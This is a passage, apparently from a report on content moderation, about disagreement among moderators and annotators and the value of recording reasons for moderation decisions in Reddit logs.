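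People do not always agree on what good judgement requires. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served, on average, 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, but it may also show that senior moderators more often make the final decision. Majumdar and colleagues asked annotators to compare the decisions of two models that had disagreed about a post. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect.

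Flexible judgement is therefore most useful where a written rule leaves out something relevant, such as intent, and it is easier to defend if the person gives a reason. With a recorded reason, the next moderator can treat a similar comment the same way, and the team can see which filter to change. In the Reddit logs, only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 16%, came with a reason that the researchers could interpret.
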